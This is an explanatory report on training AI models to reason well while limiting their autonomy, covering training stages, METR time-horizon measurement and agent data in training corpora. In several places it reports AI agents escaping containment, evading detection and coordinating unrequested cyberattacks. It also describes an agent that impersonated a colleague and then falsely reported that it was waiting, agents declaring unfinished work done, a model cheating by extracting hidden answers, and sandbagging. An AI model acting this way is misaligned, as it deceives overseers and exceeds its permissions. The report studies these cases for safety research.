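# Training AI models to reason well without making them strong autonomous agents

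## The goal and the stages of training where it can be pursued

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, usually a large language model, which is a neural network that learns from text and produces text. Developers currently train these models to reason, for example by proving a theorem, finding the fault in a program or working through a chemistry problem. They also train them to act for long stretches without supervision. An autonomous agent is a model run in a loop in which it takes an action, sees the result and continues towards a goal, without anyone approving each step. Some AI safety researchers would like models to do a great deal of reasoning and very little of this unsupervised action.

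A model that meets this goal could correctly prove a mathematician's conjecture or find the faulty line in a programmer's file. It would fail if given a company's codebase and a week to move everything to a new database. By the second day it would have lost track of which tables it had already moved, and on the third it would wrongly report the job as finished. Users would still get help with proofs and debugging, but they would lose the ability to delegate a week of unattended work.

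Events in 2026 explain much of the interest in this goal. AI agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them, tried to evade detection and worked together to launch cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Such conduct takes many linked steps. When a model only answers questions, its output goes only to a person, who can throw away a bad proof. This does not protect against a human attacker, who can take a good bug report and do the week of persistent work himself.

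Whether a developer can build such a model is a separate question from whether anyone should want one. A restriction on training suppresses autonomy if the model remains a poor agent after a serious attempt to teach it the missing skill, but only delays autonomy if the skill returns with little effort. It does damage if it also makes the model worse at reasoning.

### How a developer builds a frontier model

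In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and, at every position, adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes this text as "a large fraction of everything ever digitized" in his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* At this stage, the developer can restrict what the model learns by choosing the text. Some of it consists of records of software agents at work, including their commands, error messages and second attempts, and the developer can filter these out.

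Mid-training is a loose term for continued next-word training on selected mathematics, code and other useful material. Developers often lengthen the training passages at this stage so that the model learns to handle more text at once. A developer who wants a weaker agent can stop lengthening them early.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of the output the developer wants. These are questions with good worked answers for a reasoner and trajectories for an agent. A trajectory is a full record of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt at a task, and the model learns the format and habits of tool use from these records. The developer can keep the worked answers and drop the trajectories.

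In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer sets a task, lets the model make many attempts, checks each one and adjusts the weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final reward, is called an episode. RL suits tasks that a machine can check, such as writing formal proofs, which a proof checker can verify, or programs, which can be run against tests. Bengio divides the RL stage into three regimes. In reasoning training, the model writes a private chain of thought before it answers, and the reward depends on the answer. In agentic training, it learns to use software tools and deal with people to complete tasks. In alignment training, it earns reward for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would approve of.

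A developer who wants a model that reasons well without being a strong agent can keep the reasoning training and drop or reduce the agentic training. If some agentic training has to stay, the developer can limit each episode to a few turns (a turn is one output of the model and the reply it gets), or reward each step by itself, so that no step earns credit for what later steps achieve. These measures do not fully separate the two abilities, because a chain of thought can run to many pages in which the model plans, abandons approaches and repairs mistakes, and an agent needs the same habits. If most of an agent's skill comes from reasoning training, leaving out training with tools will do little to limit the model as an agent.

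The last stage is deployment. The developer, or a customer, puts the model inside a scaffold (also called a harness), which is ordinary software that supplies tools, keeps notes and calls the model in a loop. At this stage the developer can store nothing between sessions, leave the weights unchanged after release and require a person to approve each action. These restrictions hold only while the developer controls how people reach the model, because anyone with free access can write a different scaffold. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report a recurring finding that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can finish, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold.

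### Long tasks, long context and long memory

A developer who wants to withhold "long" work has to know what "long" refers to, because researchers use the word for three different things. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions between the starting state and completion. This is a property of the task, whichever system attempts it. Context length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can attend to at once, and it depends on the model and the machinery that serves it. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, which has it when information from one step or session is still available at a later one, whether word for word in the context, in an outside store or in the weights.

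Context length, task length and long-term memory vary independently. A scaffold can let a model with a short context complete a task of very many steps by summarising along the way, though the summaries may omit a detail that later matters. A system with a huge context may start every session with no memory of earlier ones. A chatbot that stores its user's preferences has long-term memory but may never face a long task. So a cap on context length does not cap task length, and a ban on stored memory does not prevent projects that fit into one session.

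The term "time horizon" can also mislead. A model's time horizon is usually the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, typically 50% or 80%. Chen and colleagues note that this figure has grown roughly exponentially across recent model generations, but decline to call the trend a law. Their own horizon counts steps instead, and a task can be long by one measure and short by the other. For example, a proof that takes a mathematician a month may take a model a single step, with one prompt and one answer. A strong reasoner that is a weak agent would do well on such tasks, so a test that counts only human hours could mistake it for a strong agent.

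The "gap" in the survey's title is between what a model can do in one response and what a system built around it can reliably finish over many. Chen and colleagues describe frontier models that solve, in one response, problems that would have been research contributions a few years ago. In an agent loop, the same models lose track of earlier decisions, declare unfinished jobs done and drift away from the goal. This is mildly encouraging for the proposal, since it suggests that the two abilities are already partly separate without anyone trying to separate them. But most of the work surveyed consists of attempts to close the gap, and if a better scaffold closes part of it, the model already had part of the missing ability.

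### Why some researchers want less agency

Bengio traces the 2026 incidents to the stages of training. The people who wrote the pretraining text were pursuing goals, and a model that imitates the text reproduces patterns that reflect those goals. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded behaviour more probable, and after training the system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. He calls such a system goal-seeking, using the term as shorthand for a mechanism without implying consciousness. Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it are intermediate goals that help with almost any final goal, and agents with overlapping goals benefit from cooperating. Larger models trained for longer are also better at finding actions that achieve their goals, so Bengio expects that such behaviour could become more severe unless developers revisit the principles on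 which they train their most advanced models.

He offers all this as hypotheses. If they are right, goal-seeking has several sources, and removing only agentic training would eliminate one of them. The resulting model would have less practice at long sequences of action, which would limit the reach of its misbehaviour, but it would still be inclined to please raters or to give answers that satisfy a faulty check.

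Bengio's own research programme tries to remove the cause. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and assist in the research needed to build smarter systems safely. The paper also lists more modest ways to make an agent less dangerous, including narrowing its knowledge, limiting the actions it can take and making sure that it "can only plan over a short horizon". The last of these is close to the goal of a reasoner that cannot run a long project.

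Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree, in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero in Montreal. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal, such as a chess engine's preference for winning over losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. They argue that removing any one pillar greatly reduces the danger, and their design limits affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence. In their view, a model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but a scaffold, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can easily make it so.

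The goal of a reasoner that is a weak agent doesn't fit this scheme well, because persistence over many steps is not one of the pillars. A developer who keeps RL on checkable problems and drops long tool-use episodes ends up with a model that is intelligent, has few practised affordances and keeps whatever goal-directedness the reasoning training gave it. Memory is also hard to place. Fornasiere and colleagues count it as part of intelligence, while Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, describes the aim as a completely non-agentic AI that is also "memoryless and state-less". The two statements agree if the first uses memory to mean learned knowledge and the second uses it to mean records carried from one query to the next, which are what a developer would withhold.

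LawZero's design changes both the training data and the training signal. Before training, a process called contextualization sorts text into factual statements, such as direct measurements and proven results, and communication acts, which enter the data only as the fact that a certain source made a certain claim. If the internet filled up with pages declaring the Earth flat, a system trained this way would learn more about the people who write such pages and nothing new about the Earth. The training signal must satisfy consequence invariance, which means that no part of it may depend on what happens in the world as a result of the system's output. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that training must be myopic, concerned only with answering the present query accurately, and that this rules out methods similar to standard reinforcement learning.

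LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a product called the Predictor, which takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and outputs a probability, such as 0.05. Surrounding software checks whether the prediction is safe to release. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. The software then has the Predictor estimate the chance of serious harm if the user sees that number and if the user does not. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the software withholds the prediction. A separate component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning. The design does not require the generator to be neutral, because the estimator evaluates its output.

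A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, so a system that understood this could in principle score well by making self-fulfilling predictions. LawZero's approach is to ask only counterfactual questions in training, of the form "what would be the probability of this event if you were to output that answer?" Fornasiere and colleagues say that checking the accuracy of the replies remains an open problem.

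LawZero's case for the rest of the design is a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). To do serious harm, a Predictor would have to give dishonest answers in a coordinated way across many queries, and the training penalises such a pattern and does not push towards it. Under stated assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is therefore very small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the result does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor. The last exclusion is a large gap for anyone worried about autonomous work, because any agency the system needs, such as searching or using tools, goes into separate, auditable code around the Predictor, and code is the easiest part of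 a system to replace.

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a policy version of the goal. Differential development means holding back the most dangerous capabilities while speeding up the most helpful ones. Forethought would give an international project a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a computation threshold and aim at AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build other frontier systems. Governments would pay for AI that helps people with forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and making agreements. Forethought singles out AI research because progress becomes extremely fast once AI can do all of it, leaving people little time to respond to anything else.

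Forethought draws its line somewhere other than between reasoning and autonomy. A model that never works alone for more than an hour might still be forbidden if it did enough of the thinking for human AI researchers, while an agent that books freight around the clock might be permitted. Forethought's general idea that a developer can steer which abilities a frontier model has still applies to a limit on autonomy, as does its argument about enforcement. Forethought argues that training runs of this size are so expensive that only a handful of companies could break the rules, and inspectors could watch those few closely. A reader commenting on the note asks how anyone would draw a bright line around "AI that can meaningfully autonomously do AI R&D", which is a fair question about a limit on autonomy too.

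### The pull towards agents

Much of the case against the goal rests on the expectation that nobody will stick to it. The writer Gwern Branwen argued this in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where a tool AI is a system that only informs a person, who then decides and acts. His economic argument is that a person in the loop is slow and costs money, so a firm whose AI acts by itself will outcompete one whose AI waits for approval. His technical argument is more fundamental. A system that learns which data to look at, which computation to run next, when to consult outside software and when to stop will reason better than one that cannot make those choices, and reinforcement learning can teach a system to make them. A developer who wants only better reasoning therefore has a motive to train something rather like agency.

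The technical half has held up well, since the reasoning regime that Bengio describes is reinforcement learning over a model's own steps of thought. But training a model this way does not necessarily teach it to carry out a week-long project. A model chooses the next line of a proof within a single answer, while nothing outside changes, whereas a project involves other people, tools that fail and the consequences of earlier decisions.

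One reply on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers debate, is that reasoning learned through RL may be easier to oversee. A model that writes out its intermediate steps leaves a record that a person or another program can read, unlike a model that reaches the answer entirely inside its weights. This helps only if the written steps reflect the computation behind the answer, and rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that they do. If they do, easier oversight is a reason to keep training models to reason with RL. The argument is weaker for agents, whose records after a week may be longer than anyone will read.

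Another objection is that some sciences may need AI that can work over long periods. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that in mathematics and program search a machine can check a candidate solution with negligible effort, often immediately, and that methods which generate and score many candidates have improved bounds on problems open for decades. In biology each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so she argues that AI there must reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. If she is right, being unable to sustain long work would limit a model much more in biology than in mathematics. Bengio et al. (2025) are more optimistic, saying that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs without RL agents. The two positions are closer than they sound, because in Zitnik's version the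 AI keeps the record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists still choose which experiments to pursue. The system as a whole needs persistent memory and must work over months, but it doesn't make those choices itself.

Forethought's partial answer to the economic pull is that companies could still make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research. This answer works poorly for autonomy, because many customers want to buy unattended work. Forethought also warns that third parties might augment a permitted model, for example by fine-tuning, into one with the forbidden capability, and this risk applies fully to autonomy. Thomson Reuters, an information company, claims in a technical report on its own method that a wide range of institutions can reach frontier performance by further training open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If that is even roughly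 correct, many people besides the original developer could do the later stages of training and put back what the developer left out.

### LawZero in late 2026

LawZero has funding and a theory for Scientist AI but has not announced a finished system. LawZero (2026) reported on 27 July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the system at scale. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. LawZero's research page lists papers but no trained Scientist AI. One paper reports that existing open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when the researchers had tampered with their internal activations. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component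 at increasing scales.

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, an article in the Canadian news outlet The Logic, describes LawZero's immediate goal as a guardrail that attaches to existing commercial models and checks them. Saine, who joined LawZero from the research institute Mila, told the outlet that "maybe at the end" there would be a wholly new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude. Until then, the strong reasoners in use will be other companies' models, which have had agentic training. LawZero's July announcement also names agentic extensions of the Predictor as a current research direction.

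## Measuring reasoning and autonomy separately

A developer who restricts training needs one set of tests for reasoning, another for autonomous work, and a rule for interpreting the two scores together. The developer should choose all three before training starts, because someone who picks the tests afterwards can usually find some on which the restriction seems to have worked.

The reasoning set is simpler to build. Each question consists of one prompt and one answer, with no tools or outside feedback. Suitable questions include mathematics problems with checkable answers, formal proofs and short programs written to a specification. The model may write a chain of thought up to a length limit that is the same for every version under test.

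Autonomy is harder to isolate, because most long tasks are also hard tasks. If an agent fails to find a subtle bug on the third step of two hundred, we learn nothing about its persistence. So part of the autonomy set should consist of long chains of easy steps. Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, comes close. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) reports that Vending-Bench runs exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple, and that every model in the original evaluation had runs that went wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. The tasks must also be hard to split into independent parts. A strong reasoner could solve a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems in parallel, so they amount to a one-hour task done a thousand times.

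### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, mostly under the same instructions as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then puts a model in a scaffold, runs it six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

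The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, so the odds of success on a task of length t are (T/t)^β, where T is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success is odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. That makes β about 0.8, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%.

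The relevant success rate depends on the concern. A customer who wants to leave an agent unattended overnight cares about rates of 80% or higher. For misuse, the relevant rate is 50% or lower, because an attacker who loses nothing by failing can run the agent again.

METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks in January. On this suite, the horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, whose confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. GPT-5's horizon had been 138 minutes on the older suite, so changing the tasks and testing software raised the same model's measured horizon by more than half. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, so its current values differ somewhat from the January ones.

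In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is beyond the range the tasks can measure, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot.

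METR has since begun to raise the ceiling. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. An autonomy set made only of tasks that a program can score would miss this kind of weakness.

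In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the spread between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. A developer comparing a restricted model with an unrestricted one needs only the ratio of their horizons on the same tasks, and an error in the human times largely cancels out of that ratio.

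The same ratio between time horizons can reflect different losses of ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes but rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. A restriction that cuts a model's horizon from 30 minutes to 3 therefore removes much less ability than one that cuts it from 5 hours to 30 minutes, though both are tenfold cuts.

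Time horizons measured on clean benchmarks don't carry over directly to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, which puts the 50% horizon near three hours. Success also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own upward adjustment, and about 9 minutes inside Google, against 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project. A researcher who knows the codebase is much quicker, so the same piece of work counts as a shorter task inside a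 company.

### Turns, tokens, minutes and effects

Several of the restrictions a developer might try are limits on turns or tokens, which need not match human working time. Wang and colleagues give an example of how much these measures can differ. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

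The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes and changed the outside world twice, by renaming the account and sending the message. Wang and colleagues argue that those two changes are what matter. Both came before the waiting began, so a limit of 20 turns would have saved a good deal of computing but prevented none of the harm. Limiting outside changes, or requiring a person to approve each one, would have caught the renaming.

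The horizon a task requires can differ from the horizon of an actual run, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. A weak agent may therefore produce longer runs than a strong one. Evaluations on the autonomy set need to record the length of the shortest known solution to each task, along with the number of turns, tokens, minutes and outside changes in every attempt. A restriction may reduce one of these without affecting the others.

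### Why better reasoning lengthens autonomy

Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, one wrong step ruins the task, and errors on different steps are independent. The chance of finishing is then p^n. The longest task the agent completes with probability q has ln(q)/ln(p) steps.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps and an 80% chance of finishing one of about 22. If its accuracy rises to 99.9%, those lengths grow to about 690 and 220 steps. The tenfold increase comes from making a tenth as many mistakes, without any training in planning, keeping notes or persevering. A developer who makes a model reason better should therefore expect its time horizon to grow, even if the model never sees an agent task in training.

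*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, also attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better logical reasoning and tool use. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a fraction r of its errors, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine errors in ten therefore does as well as one that is right 99.9% of the time and repairs none. A developer who wants strong reasoning without strong autonomy has to accept a high p and try to keep r low, which is difficult because a model that checks its own proofs also gets practice at repairing errors.

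Later evidence shows that the independence assumption is false for real agents, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. METR's own data already fit the assumption badly. Under the formula, the 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but for GPT-5 it is 5.5 times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Much of the failure evidently comes from particular tasks that the model cannot do, and practice at avoiding slips would not help with those. The conclusion about reasoning still holds, because a model that reasons better also has fewer tasks it cannot do.

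### Three verdicts and a scorecard

Better reasoning lets a model complete longer tasks on its own, so a short autonomous time horizon is hard to interpret without a control. The control is a version of the model with the same pretraining and reasoning training but without the restriction on autonomy. The developer tests both versions, then tries hard to teach the restricted one to work autonomously and tests it again.

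A fall in the reasoning score means damage, whatever happens to the horizon. If the score holds up, the developer can distinguish suppression from delay by measuring how much data and computing it takes to give the restricted model the withheld skill. The computing can be expressed as a percentage of the amount used for the control's agentic training. The developer also has to say in advance how much of the skill must return to count as recovery, for instance a horizon at least half as long as the control's.

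The table uses invented numbers to show how this would work for an imaginary model that a developer trained four times, once as a control and once under each of three restrictions. The developer was willing to spend up to 25% of the control's agentic training budget on each attempt to restore the skill.

| Version | Reasoning score | 50% horizon as trained | 50% horizon after retraining | Recovery cost | Verdict |
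|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80% | 10 hours | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Restriction A | 79% | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | more than 25% | suppresses |
| Restriction B | 80% | 1 hour | 9 hours | 1% | delays |
| Restriction C | 61% | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | more than 25% | damages |

Restrictions A and B look the same until the retraining, so a developer who stopped at the third column would release both with equal confidence. Restriction C also leaves the model a poor agent, but perhaps only because it reasons worse. In the simple model above, ten times as many errors per step would shorten the horizon tenfold. The control's 10-hour horizon is deliberately below METR's 16-hour limit, because with a control above that limit the developer could only put a lower bound on how much the restriction had shortened the horizon.

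The entry "more than 25%" is a lower bound only for the methods tried, and a better method might restore restriction A's missing skill at 3%. A verdict of suppression is therefore provisional, whereas one successful recovery at a low percentage is enough to establish delay permanently.

### Ruling out a misleading score

A model can score badly as an agent because its scaffold is poor. In an extreme case covered in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, with a scaffold specialised for OpenAI's models, but 62.7% with a neutral one. Differences on METR's tasks are usually smaller. When METR moved its tests from one software system to another in January, the result for OpenAI's o3 on the old tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and METR concluded that o3 and GPT-4o were somewhat sensitive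 to scaffold. A scaffold that suits an ordinary model may work badly for a restricted one, for instance if it relies on long contexts that the restricted model never learned to use.

Refusals can lower a score too. Tamindir, a Turkish technology site, reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that the best agent completed only 12% of the realistic work tasks in a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which set a limit of eight hours per task. SemiAnalysis attributed part of the low scores to safety filters. Excluding the three fields where the filters were triggered (cybersecurity, biology and alignment) moved GPT-6 Astra from third place to first.

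Errors can also make the restriction look more effective than it is. If the control model cheats, its measured time horizon will be too long, which exaggerates the gap between it and the restricted model. METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The cheating included extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The developer has to read the control's successful runs as carefully as the restricted model's failures.

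The hardest case to rule out is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a task it can do. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that sandbagging was unlikely, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could mislead. Both checks depend on the developer's cooperation, and the review is only as reliable as the written reasoning.

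METR's routine gives a rough idea of how much work a careful test takes. Its staff first use a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then make about 1,000 runs on a separate test set, check whether the model had enough tokens, and have several people review any run that looks like cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks, including a dataset of conceptual arguments and a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, but still called the evaluation preliminary.

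Claiming that a model cannot do long autonomous work takes more effort than this, because the tester has to show that nobody else could get a better result. That means trying several scaffolds, including one built around the restricted model's weaknesses, and then fine-tuning the model on successful trajectories. The fine-tuning also measures how much training it takes to restore the model's ability to do long tasks. If a few hundred examples are enough, the restriction only delays the return of that ability, though the developer may never learn whether the model already had the skill without showing it or was slightly short of it.

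## Keeping agent transcripts out of the training text

Agent transcripts, which are trajectories in written form, are the obvious material to remove from the pretraining text. By learning to predict the commands in a transcript, the model learns which command a competent agent issues after a given history. Researchers call this imitation learning when they do it deliberately. They maximise the sum of log π(a_t | h_t) over the steps of each transcript, where a_t is the action at step t, h_t is everything that came before it, and π is the probability that the model gives to that action. Pretraining on the raw transcript also trains the model to predict the replies from the terminal or website, so it learns something about what commands do.

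Removing agent transcripts from the web text works only if the model can't learn agent skills from other training data. But developers now train on large amounts of text that other models wrote, and many of those models are agents.

### Published recipes for agent data

Anyone can download agent transcripts in bulk. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe several collections on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. They also built a larger collection at the chip company Nvidia and released most of it. A crawler gathering pretraining text can pick up these transcripts. Frontier developers rarely publish their corpora, so outsiders cannot tell how much agent text is already in them.

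The Nvidia collection consists of records of an agent working in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. For part of it, Pi and colleagues wrapped 162,692 mathematics problems, 31,960 programming problems and 31,661 code repair tasks in instructions for terminal work, then had DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solve them there. For the rest, a language model invented new tasks by reworking existing problems or by combining a few skills from a list that included parsing files and searching graphs. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted these too, which brought the total to about 490,000 records.

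Pi and colleagues fine-tuned models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family on this collection and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks such as compiling code or configuring a system. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 2.5% to 13.0%, the 14-billion model from 4.0% to 20.2% and the 32-billion model from 3.4% to 27.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher, scores 38.2%. Before this training, the largest of the three scored about the same as the smaller ones, which is some encouragement to developers who hope to improve a model's general ability without also improving its agent skill.

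The breakdown by data source, for the 8-billion model, is less comforting. The margins of error are about two points either way.

| Training data | Trajectories | Terminal-Bench 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5% |
| Mathematics problems solved in a terminal | 162,692 | 5.4% |
| Programming problems solved in a terminal | 31,960 | 6.3% |
| Code repair | 31,661 | 7.0% |
| All adapted problems | 226,313 | 9.7% |
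| New tasks built from existing problems | 124,366 | 6.2% |
| New tasks built from a list of skills | 139,841 | 12.4% |

The model appears to have learned some terminal work from records of DeepSeek-V3.2 solving mathematics problems by issuing commands. A filter that sorts documents by subject would label those records as mathematics and keep them, so the filter also has to check the form of the text.

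The filter also has to catch failed attempts. On the invented tasks, training on every trajectory gave 12.4%, while training only on those that passed their tests gave 5.1%. Much of that gap may come from quantity, since only 83,448 of the 264,207 trajectories were successful. But Pi and colleagues also credit the failed attempts with showing the model what errors look like and how an agent recovers from them. *Marathoner (2026)* instead collects very long runs from a strong proprietary model, keeps only those with full reward, and fine-tunes on them as a foundation for later reinforcement learning. KLong, another model for long tasks, also relied on distilled trajectories.

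Truncating transcripts is a weaker measure than removing them, because it makes the model somewhat less persistent but still leaves a working agent. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the Nvidia collection with every trajectory truncated at a fixed number of tokens, and gave each resulting model eight attempts at every task in an older version of Terminal-Bench. Truncating at about 4,000 tokens produced 78 successful attempts, roughly 70% of the 111 produced by truncating at about 12,000. Truncating at about 16,000 produced 110. The models trained on the shortest transcripts tended to stop too early, and they recovered from a visible error in 61 successful runs, against 82 for the 12,000-token version.

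Other open models were trained on the same kind of material. *Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026)*, the report on another Nvidia model, lists 490,000 terminal samples made by the same method, with DeepSeek-V3.2 again as the teacher. *Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026)* adds synthetic trajectories for fixing real problems reported on GitHub. Its mathematics data, apart from proofs, consists of 1.8 million samples in which the teacher called tools and 1.9 million in which it did not. Almost half of this apparent reasoning data is therefore also practice in tool use. Moonshot's coding model Kimi-Dev got such practice earlier in training, from interaction patterns in its mid-training data.

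### Copying a competitor's agent

A developer can also obtain agent transcripts by querying another developer's model and training on its outputs, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller ones. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

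Anthropic's figures suggest that about 99% of this traffic came from campaigns directed mainly at agent skills. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, nearly 80% of the total, aimed at agentic coding, tool use and the coordination of tools. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million, aimed at agentic reasoning, tool use, coding and agents that operate a computer, along with data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges targeted reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, and replacements for politically sensitive queries. The 99% figure is an upper bound on the share of exchanges that sought agent skills, because Moonshot's campaign had other targets too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

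The number of exchanges later grew. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives more than 23 million for Moonshot over the same months. These totals do not separate agent work from other uses, but Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists agentic capabilities and tool use among the usual targets, along with coding, data analysis and logical reasoning.

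All these attributions come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping the copying and cites the campaigns as support for export controls on chips. Even allowing for that, the pattern of demand suggests that laboratories with large budgets believe training on transcripts transfers agent skill.

The September report also describes proxy services that resell access to American models, often save the exchanges without their customers' knowledge, and sell the records to laboratories. A developer who wants a weak agent has to check data bought from vendors as carefully as web pages, because a dataset sold as reasoning examples may contain another company's agent logs.

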